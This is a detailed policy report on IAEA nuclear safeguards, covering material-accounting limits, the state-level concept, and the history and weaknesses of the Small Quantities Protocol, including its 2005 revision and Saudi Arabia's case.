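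NPPP (2014), a working paper from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, states that the peaceful use of nuclear power depends on being able to prevent bomb-grade material from going missing at such plants. Expectations for accounting for this material have been low since the IAEA was founded. Sokolski cites congressional hearings from 1957 and 1958 which established that as much as 10% of fuel production could easily go unaccounted for, even under strict inspection. Measurement has improved since then, but plants have grown so large that losing track of a small percentage of their material still leaves a large amount unaccounted for.

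Sokolski suggests letting inspectors raise false alarms more than 5% of the time, so that smaller gaps would count as suspicious. This would help a little. With a false alarm rate of 10%, inspectors would have a 90% chance of noticing the loss of 8 kilograms if the standard deviation of a plant's measurement error were at most 3.1 kilograms. At a rate of 1%, the limit is 2.2 kilograms. Both limits are far too tight for an 8-tonne plant if its ordinary gap runs to tens of kilograms.

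Closing the accounts more often helps more. The same plant separates about 670 kilograms in a month, and a 1% measurement error on that is less than 7 kilograms, so a state that removed a whole SQ at once would have a harder time hiding it. But if a state took 700 grams a month, the error would still hide each removal, and the state would have 8 kilograms by the end of the year.

Inspectors therefore rely on methods that do not depend on weighing material. At enrichment plants they wipe surfaces and analyse the particles they collect. A few particles at the wrong enrichment are evidence however much the plant has made. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who judged that this method had dramatically improved the IAEA's ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium since 1995. But Miller noted that safeguards could not detect a plant making more *low* enriched uranium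 than it declared, and a hidden plant could then enrich the excess further.

Cameras can also fail without the IAEA knowing. Sokolski reports that an internal IAEA audit from May 2005 found 12 blackouts of more than 30 hours over six years, which the agency discovered only when inspectors arrived to download the recordings. Remote transmission has become more common in the two decades since, but the blackouts show why Sokolski wants near real-time surveillance. He also wants the IAEA to say openly which plants it can safeguard and which it can only monitor, and he wants states to protect the plants it can only monitor as they protect military sites.

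The other structural problem is that the quantity goal applies to one accounting area at a time, but a state can take material for a single weapon from several. Suppose a state has four plants, each with accounts accurate enough to give inspectors a 90% chance of noticing the loss of 8 kilograms. If the state takes 2 kilograms from each, each plant's balance has about an 8% chance of triggering an alarm, and the chance that at least one of the four does is about 27%.

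Adding the four balances together and testing the total raises the chance of an alarm only to about 30%, with the false alarm rate held at 1%, because the measurement errors add up as well. To catch this kind of theft, inspectors need better measurements or some other sign of what the state is doing, such as traces of the workshop where it would turn the plutonium into metal.

### Grading states by how fast they could get there

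In 1991, Iraq exposed the weakness of checking plant by plant. Rockwood writes that inspectors had looked for undeclared production only at declared plants. Some critics have since argued that the IAEA is allowed to follow up signs of undeclared material but not to search for them. Hans Blix, the director general during the reforms of the 1990s, had already addressed that point in 1995 with the story of a man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

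The agency responded by planning its work state by state. It has called this the "state-level concept" since its report for 2004, although Rockwood stresses that the practice was older than the name. A team assigned to each state lists the state's possible routes to one SQ, a step the IAEA calls acquisition path analysis.

In an example that the IAEA gave its Board, reproduced by NTI, a state has a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. It might divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a hidden site, irradiate them in the reactor and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. The IAEA sets a "technical objective" for each step, which is to detect it if it happens. It can use ordinary inspections at the declared plant and reactor, but to detect the hidden steps it needs other methods, such as environmental samples from the state's research sites,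 published scientific work, and the extra access that an Additional Protocol allows. The analysis covers only what a state could do technically, not whether it wants to.

Since 2023 the agency has applied a more standardised version, which it describes in IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Experts from member states helped it define a model of an undeclared plant, with standard times for processing one SQ, so that two teams looking at similar countries should reach similar estimates. Each path then falls into one of three classes by length:

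| Class | Time for the state to complete the path |
|---|---|
| Near term | Two years or less |
| Medium term | Between two and five years |
| Long term | Five years or more |

Paths that are short or involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing get higher detection goals and therefore more inspection effort. The team converts these goals into targets for each step and chooses inspections to meet them. Senior managers and a committee in the safeguards department review the plan before the head of the department approves it.

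This partly answers the objection about HALEU, because the same fuel is on a short path in a state that has an enrichment plant and on a longer path in a state that would have to build one. It also addresses the problem of separate accounting areas, at least in planning, because a path can run through any number of sites.

The size of the SQ still matters because every path ends when the state has one SQ. A hypothetical state whose only source of plutonium is a small reactor that yields 2 kilograms a year would need four years to accumulate 8 kilograms, ignoring the time for the other steps, so its path is medium term. With the Department of Energy's 4 kilograms, the path would take two years and become near term, and with the NRDC's 1 kilogram it would take six months. The state would be no more capable, but it would get more of the inspectors' attention. In a system that grades states by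 time, lowering the SQ shifts inspection effort towards states with slow sources of material.

By June 2025 the IAEA had plans under the revised procedure for 45 states. The expected yearly number of inspections changed little, staying the same or falling for almost all of these states and rising slightly in a few. The agency says the changes had to fit within the safeguards department's existing resources, so the procedure mainly redistributes effort.

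Some governments dislike the whole approach because it treats states differently. The dispute broke out in 2012, when Russia challenged the concept at the IAEA's General Conference. This surprised Rockwood, since Russia had backed the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Other states shared some of its worries. They feared that officials in Vienna would make political and subjective judgments, and they asked what authority the secretariat had to proceed without the Board's approval. In 2026 the Russian Mission to the UN still described state-level approaches as "merely an experiment" until the Board has considered a full report and made a decision. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the Treaty is milder, but insists on close consultation and on the state's agreement to the practical arrangements.

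The IAEA replies that it can "differentiate between States without discrimination". The goals depend on a state's technical capabilities, its type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about it, and the same rules apply to every state. INFCIRC/153 supports this, since it directs the agency to concentrate on the material closest to weapons use. Rockwood adds that the drafters considered and rejected limiting inspections to the material a state reports.

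The reply is convincing on the law, but the critics have a better case on trust. In NTI's collection, Valery Bytchkov and Jill Cooley point out that the results depend on each team's judgment of what a state can do and how quickly it could learn the rest. The finished plans are internal documents that even the state concerned does not see, and no outsider has assessed how well they work. Bytchkov and Cooley recommended standard methods for estimating times and explicit performance targets, and the revised procedure now has both. The revised procedure does not settle the complaint about secrecy, although the agency consults national authorities on inspections in the field and has explained the procedure to 25 members of the Board.

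All 45 states have an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for each of them, so they are the countries it knows best. As of August 2025, the agency was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, including those with no Additional Protocol.

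## What did the 1974 Small Quantities Protocol switch off?

Many parties to the NPT have no reactor, fuel plant or plutonium store, and their nuclear material may amount to a few grams in a university laboratory. Each must still conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, with the same procedures that apply to a country with fifty nuclear power stations.

Those procedures take a lot of work. The state has to keep accounts, send in reports and negotiate "subsidiary arrangements", which set out how the procedures apply at each site, and it pays its own costs. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, a brief from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, point out that the countries concerned are often developing ones, which may lack the necessary laws or regulator. The time the IAEA spends on a few grams also leaves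 it less time for plants that handle tonnes. In its guide for these states, the IAEA says the protocol is meant to lighten this burden "while retaining the integrity of the safeguards system".

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) that the Board had approved such protocols since 1971. In August 1974 the IAEA published a standard version (the "original text") alongside its standard safeguards agreement. By July 2005 the Board had approved protocols for 90 states, and 76 were in force, covering about 40% of the treaty's parties.

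The protocol probably reduced inspections only modestly. Under the full agreement, the agency may make at most one routine inspection a year at sites this small, and it need not make any, so it could have left most of these states nearly alone without the protocol. The reporting duty that would have helped the agency most was also the easiest to meet, since a state with no nuclear material could have sent a letter saying so. The original text removed this duty along with the more demanding ones.

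### Who qualified

A state had to pass two tests. Its nuclear material had to stay within certain limits (the quantity test), and none of it could be in a facility (the facility test).

The facility test applies however little nuclear material a state has. A state with a few hundred grams of uranium-235 in a research reactor would pass the quantity test but still not qualify, because a reactor is always a facility. Under the original text, the facility test covered only nuclear material inside a facility, so a state could own a finished reactor and keep its protocol until the fuel arrived.

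The limits for the quantity test come from paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, which was written for a different purpose: letting a state with a full agreement ask the IAEA to exempt particular batches of material from safeguards, as long as the exempted total stays within the limits. A country with a dozen reactors could use it to take half a kilogram of plutonium in research samples out of the accounts. Under the IAEA model, this is a recorded change to the state's inventory, and safeguards must apply again if anyone processes or stores the samples together with safeguarded material. The country's other nuclear material stays under the full procedures.

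The protocol uses the same numbers to relieve a whole state of most safeguards procedures, without an initial inventory. The IAEA knows about exempted samples even though they are outside safeguards, but it may not know about material in a state with the original protocol, which legally remains under safeguards.

The limits compare with the IAEA's significant quantities as follows:

| Material | Most that a state could hold | Share of one SQ |
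|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1/8 |
| Uranium at 90% enrichment | 1.1 kg (1 kg of uranium-235) | 1/25 |
| Uranium at 20% | 5 kg (1 kg of uranium-235) | 1/25 |
| Uranium at 5% | 80 kg (4 kg of uranium-235) | about 1/19 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Depleted uranium, 0.5% uranium-235 or less | 20 tonnes | 1 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 |

Plutonium and enriched uranium share a single allowance of one kilogram, so the first four rows are alternatives. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Highly enriched uranium counts at its weight × enrichment, which equals its uranium-235 content. Uranium between the natural level and 20% counts at weight × 5 × enrichment², so lower grades count for much less. A state with 400 grams of plutonium, 300 grams of uranium at 90% and 20 kilograms at 5% would be at 0.4 + 0.27 + 0.25 = 0.92 kilograms and would qualify. The two uranium formulas agree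 at 20%, so the limit does not jump there, whereas the significant quantity does.

The limits are strict for direct-use material. A state at the limit would have an eighth of an SQ of plutonium or a twenty-fifth of an SQ of highly enriched uranium. This margin depends on the IAEA's SQ figures, though. The Natural Resources Defense Council proposed an SQ of one kilogram for plutonium, which is the amount a state could hold under the original text without reporting it.

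The limit for natural uranium is a whole SQ, which leaves no margin. The limits also apply to each type of material separately, so a state could in principle hold a kilogram of plutonium, ten tonnes of natural uranium, twenty tonnes of depleted uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium and still pass the quantity test. The IAEA would count those holdings as a little over three SQs.

Nobody can make a bomb from natural uranium without either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a way to separate the plutonium. These plants count as facilities, and the protocol lapses once nuclear material enters one. The generous limit for natural uranium is therefore safe only if the state has no nuclear material in a facility, and the IAEA had no way to check that in these states.

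### Does yellowcake count?

Ten tonnes is very little for a uranium mine, so it matters whether the limit covers ore concentrate, the powder (often called yellowcake) that uranium mills produce. The state must account for uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment, but not for ore. It need not account for less pure concentrate that it keeps at home, but it must tell the IAEA when it imports this material or exports it to any country other than the five nuclear-weapon states, unless the purpose is non-nuclear.

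The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2005* applies the limits to nuclear material "subject to safeguards" and counts only material that has reached the required purity. On that reading, ordinary uranium concentrate does not count in any amount, and a country that mines uranium and does nothing else with it can have a protocol. The protocol's own text is less clear, because it mentions only "nuclear material", and the definition in the agreement excludes ore and ore residue without mentioning concentrate. If a mill's product is already pure enough for enrichment, it counts on either reading, and a working mill would quickly exceed the ten-tonne limit.

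### What the original text suspended

Saudi Arabia signed a safeguards agreement with the original protocol text in June 2005 and gave up the protocol at the end of 2024. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2009) contains both documents. Part I of the agreement contains the basic promises, and Part II, Articles 26 to 96, contains the procedures. The protocol, which is about a page long, suspends Part II while the state passes both tests, "with the exception of Articles 32, 33, 38, 41 and 90". This suspends 66 of the 71 articles in Part II.

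| Subject | Full agreement | Agreement with the original protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report on all nuclear material | Due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect | None |
| Changes in stocks | Report after each month with a change | Yearly report on imports and exports only |
| Loss of material | Special report without delay | None |
| Ad hoc and routine inspections | Yes | None |
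| Special inspections | Yes, after consulting the state | None |
| New facility | Design information as soon as the state decides to build | Notice six months before nuclear material enters |

The five surviving articles give the IAEA little authority. Article 32 excludes mines and ore processing from safeguards. Article 33 sets rules for imports and exports. Articles 38 and 41 cover subsidiary arrangements and design information, which matter once a state has a facility, and Article 90 determines which state is responsible for a shipment in transit.

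The suspended articles include Article 27, which sets the aim of detecting the diversion of significant quantities in time. The significant quantity, which governs inspections elsewhere, therefore had no formal role in these states.

Part I stayed in force, so Saudi Arabia was still bound by its promises and still had to run a national accounting system. But under Part I, the IAEA verifies the state's accounts using procedures "specified in Part II", and the state provides information under provisions "set out in Part II". With Part II suspended, those procedures and provisions were not in effect.

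The Board of Governors kept its power to demand urgent action and to report a state if the agency could not verify that nothing had been diverted. Both powers depended on a report from the director general, who would first have needed some reason for suspicion.

The rule on new facilities left a particularly large gap. Reactors and enrichment plants take years to build, and nuclear material comes in at the end. A state with the original protocol could lawfully choose a site, put up the building and install the equipment without telling the IAEA, as long as it gave notice six months before the material arrived. The Board had closed this gap for other states in the 1990s by asking for design information as soon as a state decided to build. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* (2005) reported that the agency also could not establish whether an existing plant in a state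 with the original protocol was closed, idle or nearly ready.

### Why the agency could not check who qualified

The IAEA would normally check whether a state passes the two tests by asking for a list of its nuclear material and then sending inspectors. The original text suspended both steps for any state that passed. A state's own claim to have almost no nuclear material was therefore enough to suspend the checks that could have shown the claim was false.

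Because the protocol took effect on the same day as the safeguards agreement, states never had to file the initial report, which would otherwise have been due some weeks later. If the protocol had started only after a state had filed the report and inspectors had checked it, the IAEA would at least have known what nuclear material each state had at the start.

In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2005), a report to its General Conference, the IAEA acknowledged that the suspended measures included those needed to verify independently that a state meets the requirements at the start "and thereafter continues to do so". GAO found that the Board had approved the protocols without having the IAEA verify that the states were eligible. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia write that, in practice, the IAEA concluded a protocol as long as it had no information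 calling the state's eligibility into question.

Legally, the suspension depends on what nuclear material the state has and where, whatever the state tells the agency. The protocol applies "until such time as" the state has too much material or has material in a facility. If a state secretly acquired two kilograms of plutonium, all of Part II would come back into force that day, and the state would already be breaking it by failing to report. But the IAEA could not act without learning about the plutonium. If it had heard a rumour and the state had denied it, inspectors would have had no agreed right to go and check, because they could make a special inspection only if the protocol had already lapsed.

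A state could also declare itself eligible by mistake, because a government without a nuclear regulator may not know what its universities, hospitals and companies hold. Some states that declared themselves eligible may have been guessing. According to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, a quarter of the states with operative protocols had not named a contact for safeguards matters by the end of 2021. They also say that one benefit of giving up the original text is that the government learns more about activities on its own territory.

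The IAEA had some other sources. A supplier country with a full agreement has to name the recipient when it reports an export, so an ordinary purchase of uranium would show up in the seller's accounts even if the buyer reported nothing. Those accounts would not cover smuggled material or uranium that a state mines and purifies itself. The agency also used open sources and information from other governments. Kerr (2005) reports in *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* that the agency had to rely primarily on such outside information in states with a protocol but no Additional Protocol. Only 20 of the 75 protocol states that Kerr counted had an Additional Protocol in force, and even there the agency could not demand an initial report.

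Despite this, the IAEA kept issuing favourable conclusions. For 2005 it concluded that declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 77 states without an Additional Protocol, 52 of which had operative Small Quantities Protocols. This conclusion meant almost nothing for a state that had never had to declare anything. By 2024 the agency no longer drew it for states with the original protocol text.

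### How the IAEA came to see a weakness

The IAEA took about three decades to describe the exemption as a problem. While inspectors only audited declared material, they had nothing to audit in a state that had none. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA also began to look for undeclared material. But several of its new measures, including the requirement to provide design information early, relied on provisions in Part II of the safeguards agreement that the protocol suspended, so they did not apply to states with the protocol.

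Small states also began to look more relevant to safeguards in 2004, when investigations in Iran and Libya uncovered extensive secret networks that supplied sensitive nuclear technology, including one run by the former Pakistani nuclear official Abdul Qadeer Khan. A country with no nuclear industry and no inspectors may be useful to smugglers. IAEA and US State Department officials told GAO that the protocols weakened the agency's ability to detect nuclear material and equipment passing through such a country, as well as secret activities inside it.

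The IAEA gave its first formal warning about the protocol in its Safeguards Implementation Report for 2003. It wrote that it had only very limited means to verify that a state with a protocol had no undeclared activities and no more material than the limits permitted. In February 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, described the protocol to the Board as a remaining weakness of the safeguards system, and his staff began consulting governments.

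ElBaradei described the problem in full in a report to the Board on 13 May 2005, GOV/2005/33. By Kerr's account, it identified four missing powers. The agency could not require an initial report, verify one, ask for design information when a state decided to build a facility, or determine the status of any facilities. An Additional Protocol did not supply these powers. ElBaradei was not accusing any of the states, but he argued that the agency needed the right to apply appropriate verification measures in every state party to the NPT.

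ElBaradei would have preferred to abolish the protocol. The Board agreed in June that the protocol was a weakness, and in September it decided to keep it with a stricter text. Mayhew (2023) contrasts this with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which he describes as a reaction to Iraq. He considers the change to the Small Quantities Protocol proactive, since no scandal in a small state had forced the Board to act.

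### Has any state misused the exemption?

GOV/2005/33 reported no credible information that any state with a protocol was engaged in nuclear weapons activities, and no case of a state using the protocol to hide a weapons programme seems to have come to light since. The report's finding does not show how many of these states had unreported nuclear material, which the protocol's original text allowed within the limits.

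The well-known cases of hidden nuclear activity arose in states without the protocol. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria each had at least one declared research reactor, and a fuelled reactor rules out the protocol. Inspectors were visiting declared plants in Iraq before 1991, and samples they took from declared sites in North Korea between 1992 and 1994 showed that its statements about plutonium were false, so the inspection articles were in operation in both countries. The cover note to the IAEA's published agreement with Saudi Arabia mentions the protocol, while the cover note to its *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974) mentions none. In 2005, GAO listed North Korea, Egypt and Syria among states with "significant nuclear activities", which by the IAEA's definition means declared material in regular use.

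The worst failures of safeguards happened under the full procedures, so a critic of the 2005 reform could reasonably have said that the agency was closing a loophole that nobody had used. One plausible reason for the pattern is that a government that wants a bomb needs trained people, and a civilian reactor is a good place to train them and a good excuse for buying equipment, but having a reactor also disqualifies the state from the exemption.

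The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the agency had so few ways of finding one. It is stronger evidence against large programmes than small ones. An effort like Iraq's requires large plants, foreign equipment and many specialists, which other governments would have a fair chance of noticing in a country with no nuclear industry. It is therefore unlikely, though not impossible, that any of the 76 states had a serious weapons programme.

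Small experiments like those uncovered in South Korea and Egypt in 2004 would probably have stayed unknown in a state with the original protocol and no Additional Protocol, unless the scientists wrote about them. Even then, inspectors would have had no right to visit to follow up. South Korea disclosed its work that August, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. It had separated plutonium and enriched milligram amounts of uranium in the laboratory. Late that year the IAEA found evidence of undeclared work done in Egypt at least 20 years earlier, after reviewing publications by current and former Egyptian nuclear officials. The quantities in both countries were small, but *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* describes the breaches as "effectively cases of non-compliance".

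Syria shows what the six-month rule could have permitted. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria's safeguards agreement required it to declare such a building, so failing to do so was a breach. Under the original protocol, a state would have been allowed to put up the same building without declaring it until six months before the fuel was due to go in.

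## What did the 2005 revision change, and why do some states still use the old text?

In a May 2005 report, ElBaradei gave the Board of Governors a choice between rewriting the Small Quantities Protocol and abolishing it, which he preferred.

### Abolish it or rewrite it

Under abolition, the Board would have approved no more protocols and would have called on the states that had one to give it up. Small states would have had to send the IAEA the same regular accounting reports as everyone else and accept routine inspections. According to Kerr, ElBaradei favoured abolition for this reason. It would also have removed the need to decide which states qualified.

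The alternative was to keep the exemption but restore the powers the agency needed to check which states qualified for it. An IAEA official told Kerr that the draft deliberately left out routine inspections and regular accounting reports so that having a modified protocol would still differ from having no protocol.

In June the Board asked the agency's staff for more information on what each option would imply. In early September the agency held a seminar where governments could raise technical, legal and financial questions (IAEA, 2005). On 20 September the Board kept the protocol but adopted a stricter standard text and decided to approve only that text from then on. ElBaradei had recommended a different option, but he called the decision "timely and necessary".

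The two options differed less than they seem to. The full agreement would have brought little extra inspection to sites as small as those in a typical protocol state, and a university holding the same few grams each year would rarely have had a change in stocks to report. Abolition would mainly have added paperwork, in the form of formal accounts and negotiated arrangements for each site.

Abolishing the protocol would not have been quicker either. The Board could not cancel a protocol that a state had already signed, and under the option the IAEA described, the Board "would call upon" those states to rescind theirs. Governments that have since ignored a request to adopt a mild new text would probably have ignored a request to give up the exemption altogether. In hindsight the Board seems to have chosen well, though ElBaradei's option would at least have stopped the number of protocols from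 growing, and that number has grown ever since.

### What the revised text requires

The IAEA published the new wording in *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). The revised protocol keeps 30 of the 71 procedural articles in force, up from five in the original.

| Subject | Original text | Revised text | No protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report on all nuclear material | None | Required | Required |
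| Regular reports | Yearly, on imports and exports | Yearly, on imports and exports | After each month with a change in stocks |
| Report of a loss | None | Without delay | Without delay |
| Ad hoc and special inspections | None | Yes | Yes |
| Routine inspections | None | None | Yes |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material enters | As soon as the state decides to build | As soon as the state decides to build |

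A country whose only nuclear material is in one university laboratory would now first list it in an initial report and tell the agency who uses it and where. Inspectors may then visit to check the list against the material in the laboratory. After that, the country can put its imports and exports into a single yearly report, and it must warn the agency in advance if its holdings will exceed the limits.

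The Board did not change the limits, so a state can still hold up to a kilogram of plutonium and keep its protocol. But under the revised text it has to declare that plutonium, and inspectors can visit to measure it.

The facility test changed more. A state now loses the protocol once it "has taken the decision to construct or authorize construction of a facility", well before any nuclear material arrives. All the suspended articles then come back into force, including the duty to hand over design information. A state that put up a reactor building without telling the agency, as Syria is thought to have done, would therefore be in breach from the start, whether or not it had a protocol.

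The new test is also easier to check from a distance. Nobody outside a building can see fuel going into it, but a construction site shows up on satellite images, and the agency acquired more than 2,800 such images from commercial suppliers in 2025, according to Xinhua. The word "decision" leaves some room for argument, since a government may plan a reactor for years without formally deciding to build it, but a foundation pit would show that it had decided.

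The rule also covers finished plants, even empty ones. The Board called on states that had both a protocol and a planned or existing facility to give up the protocol. An IAEA official told Arms Control Today in October 2005 that "only a few countries" were in this position.

The final version was slightly milder than ElBaradei's draft. After comments from member states, the agency's staff removed the general duty to report and the general right to inspect from the list of articles that stay in force. The official said that keeping them "would not have added anything substantial", and that dropping them avoided the impression of new and unintended obligations. He was probably right on the first point, because the specific articles on the initial report and on inspections stayed on the list.

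Under the revised text, a state could still hide nuclear material by leaving it out of its initial report. Inspectors on ad hoc visits rely on that report to decide where to look, so if it lists nothing, they have no sites to visit. The agency can now ask for a special inspection, but it would need a reason. To look around more freely, it needs an Additional Protocol.

The 2005 revision requires small states to submit a signed declaration of their nuclear material, though it did not make hidden material much easier to find. Under the original text, a government could lawfully keep two hundred grams of plutonium without reporting it, but under the revised text this is a breach that one well-founded tip or one sample can prove.

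### One state at a time

The new text applied at once to states that had not yet concluded a protocol, but states that already had one could choose whether to adopt the new text. A protocol is part of an agreement between one state and the IAEA, so the Board could not alter existing protocols alone. Instead, it authorised the director general to exchange letters with each of these states to make the change. On 30 September 2005 the General Conference, in which all member states sit, encouraged them to do so "as soon as possible", but it set no deadline.

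The IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), which records each letter and reply up to 3 May 2023, shows that the first letters went out in December 2005. Palau, Ecuador and Mali had amended their protocols by 12 June 2006, the day Arms Control Association's *Efforts to Strengthen IAEA Safeguards Advance* (2006) reports that ElBaradei described the progress to the Board.

The register shows that 25 protocols were amended from 2006 to 2010, 15 from 2011 to 2015, and 11 from 2016 to 2020, with none in 2017. Ten more were amended between January 2021 and May 2023, about as fast as in the first years.

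The exchange of letters can be quick. It took the Holy See six days and the Dominican Republic forty, but Cabo Verde, which got its letter in December 2005, did not amend its protocol until September 2022. Among the 44 protocols amended in response to letters from 2005 and 2006, the median wait was about four years.

That median makes the process look faster than it was, because it leaves out most of the slowest states. For 28 states, the register lists a letter dated 8 September 2020, evidently from the round in which Rafael Grossi, director general since the previous December, wrote again to governments that had not acted. All 28 protocols predate the Board's decision, since it has approved no protocols with the original text since then. Eight of these states had amended their protocols by May 2023, and at least fifteen had amended or rescinded them by the middle of 2025. Fifteen years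 of general encouragement had persuaded none of them to act, but direct requests from a new director general persuaded more than half in less than five years.

The overall count looks like this:

| Date | Protocols in operation | Of which on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 76 | 76 |
| April 2022 | 96 | 26 |
| 30 June 2025 | 99 | 13 |

The 2022 figures come from Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, and the 2025 figures from the IAEA. All protocols once used the original text, and about one in eight still do. The total number of protocols has grown because states without a safeguards agreement have been concluding one, usually with a revised protocol attached. Twenty such protocols were in force by May 2023, and Timor-Leste's followed in 2024.

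Far fewer states have given up the exemption. The register lists eleven that had done so by May 2023, among them Jamaica, Morocco and Ghana, which the agency had approached in October 2006. Jamaica took two months to give it up and Ghana more than five years. The register also lists Syria, which has never formally rescinded its protocol, though it no longer operates. The protocol presumably lapsed when Syria fuelled its research reactor, well before Israel bombed the building in the desert.

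### Why governments did not reply

Mayhew and Pirnavskaia interviewed diplomats from states that had made the change. To amend its protocol, a state must send the agency an original paper letter accepting the new terms, usually from the head of state or the foreign minister, and several ministries may have to approve it first. Then somebody has to compile the initial report by asking hospitals, universities and companies what nuclear material they have. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia found that it helps greatly to have a "safeguards champion", a person or small group who understands the matter and does most of the work.

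Few officials in these countries have any reason to know what a safeguards agreement is. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the protocol states had no named contact, so a letter from the IAEA to one of them might not reach anyone who could answer it.

Even after a state signs an agreement, it may not take effect for years. In 2005, 42 states with a Small Quantities Protocol had signed an Additional Protocol, but only 20 had one in force. In December 2016, Oman signed an agreement to amend its Small Quantities Protocol, and the amendment took effect in the second half of 2024.

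Weak administration cannot fully explain the delays, because some of the slowest replies came from governments with ample legal staff. The United States, France and the United Kingdom each have a protocol for their territories in Latin America and the Caribbean, under a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the region. The agency wrote to Washington in December 2006, and the United States amended its protocol in July 2018. France took almost seven years. The United Kingdom received its letter in April 2012 and had still not amended its protocol eleven years later. These governments probably saw little urgency because nobody suspects hidden plutonium in places like the British Virgin Islands.

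Low priority seems the best general explanation for why some states keep the old text. A government sees little benefit in changing a text that has never caused it trouble, and the work would fall to a few officials. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia list benefits such as better coordination between ministries, a higher standing among neighbours and closer cooperation with the IAEA. These are real but modest, and unlikely to persuade a finance ministry.

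The remaining states fit this pattern. Thirteen still had the original text in June 2025. Almost all of them belong to a group of fourteen states that had it in May 2023 and are not among the changes the agency reported for 2024 and the first half of 2025. Eight of the fourteen are Caribbean or Pacific island states: Barbados, Dominica, Grenada, Kiribati, Nauru, Samoa, the Solomon Islands, and Trinidad and Tobago. The others are Bhutan, Guyana, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Nepal and Yemen. Myanmar, Nepal and Yemen have all had civil wars. Some governments may also have political reasons to refuse the revision, but there is little public evidence of this among small states.

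The agency publishes a guide for these states, trains officials, sends advisory missions and offers to support meetings in the capital where a country's diplomats can explain the issue to their ministers. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists helping states to amend or rescind the old text as one of the agency's aims for 2025. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the agency took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands.

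The IAEA's most intensive programme is COMPASS, which Grossi launched in 2020 to build up national safeguards authorities. According to the agency, the 2024 cycle included Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. Of these, only Bolivia still had the original text in 2023, and it rescinded its protocol in 2024. COMPASS goes mostly to countries whose nuclear activities are growing. That is a sensible use of money, but an island with no nuclear material will get little of it.

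### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia could have changed its protocol at any time but kept the original text for almost twenty years after its weakness was known.

Saudi Arabia asked for the protocol in the spring of 2005, just as the Board was starting to debate it. The United States tried to talk Riyadh out of it, according to a report from Vienna in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The EU and Australia also resisted, and the signing ended months of haggling, according to AFP's *UN Atomic Agency Signs Limited Inspection Agreement With Saudi Arabia* (2005). The agency was also looking into whether Saudi Arabia had been a customer of the Khan network but had found no sign of secret nuclear work. The Saudi foreign ministry said the country had no nuclear facilities or fissionable material, and IAEA officials saw no reason to doubt this, the Sun Journal reported.

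On 16 June 2005 the Board approved Saudi Arabia's agreement and its protocol. Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections* reports that the Board had misgivings but "no choice". The 1974 standard text was still in use, Saudi Arabia met its conditions by its own account, and the Board had let 75 other countries use it on the same basis. The Saudi ambassador signed the same day. Arab News' *Nuclear Pact Was Signed at Riyadh’s Initiative* (2005) reports that he promised to inform the agency about industrial and research uses of nuclear energy.

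The text a state got could depend on when it signed. The Board approved the protocols for Comoros and Saudi Arabia on the same day, but Comoros signed in December 2005, after the Board's September decision, and got the revised text. Both agreements entered into force in January 2009, a week apart. Saudi Arabia's still contained the wording the Board had rejected more than three years earlier.

That wording became important when Saudi Arabia began to build a small research reactor in Riyadh. Under the revised text, the decision to build it would have ended the protocol and required Saudi Arabia to give the agency the design. Under the original text, Saudi Arabia could keep the protocol until the fuel arrived. Meanwhile, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said publicly that his country would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the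 protocol had long since stopped suiting Saudi activities and intentions.

The register records Grossi's letter to Riyadh in September 2020. Three years later the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, announced that the kingdom would give up the protocol but gave no date. In September 2024 he told the General Conference that the kingdom had sent the formal request in July and expected the change to take effect by the end of December, according to VOA's *Saudi Arabia plans to allow tougher nuclear oversight by IAEA this year* (2024). The change took effect by then, almost sixteen years after its safeguards agreement entered into force.

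Grossi had pressed for this for years, and he deserves some credit. But the kingdom gave up little, because the protocol would have ended anyway once its reactor, which had not yet started, received fuel. Riyadh also wanted American nuclear technology, which would have been harder to get if it refused inspections. A government without a nuclear programme, such as Nauru's, has less reason to care about its standing with suppliers.

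Saudi Arabia now has a full agreement, and inspectors can make routine visits to its declared sites. It still has no Additional Protocol, which Carlson (2026) says it has long refused, and its planned nuclear agreement with the United States does not require one. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes the inspection terms the two governments sent to the Board. Inspectors could go anywhere on a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already there, but would have no such access to undeclared places. Grossi called this "very satisfactory" for that agreement, but repeated that he would like more countries to have Additional Protocols. The US Congress had not yet approved the deal.

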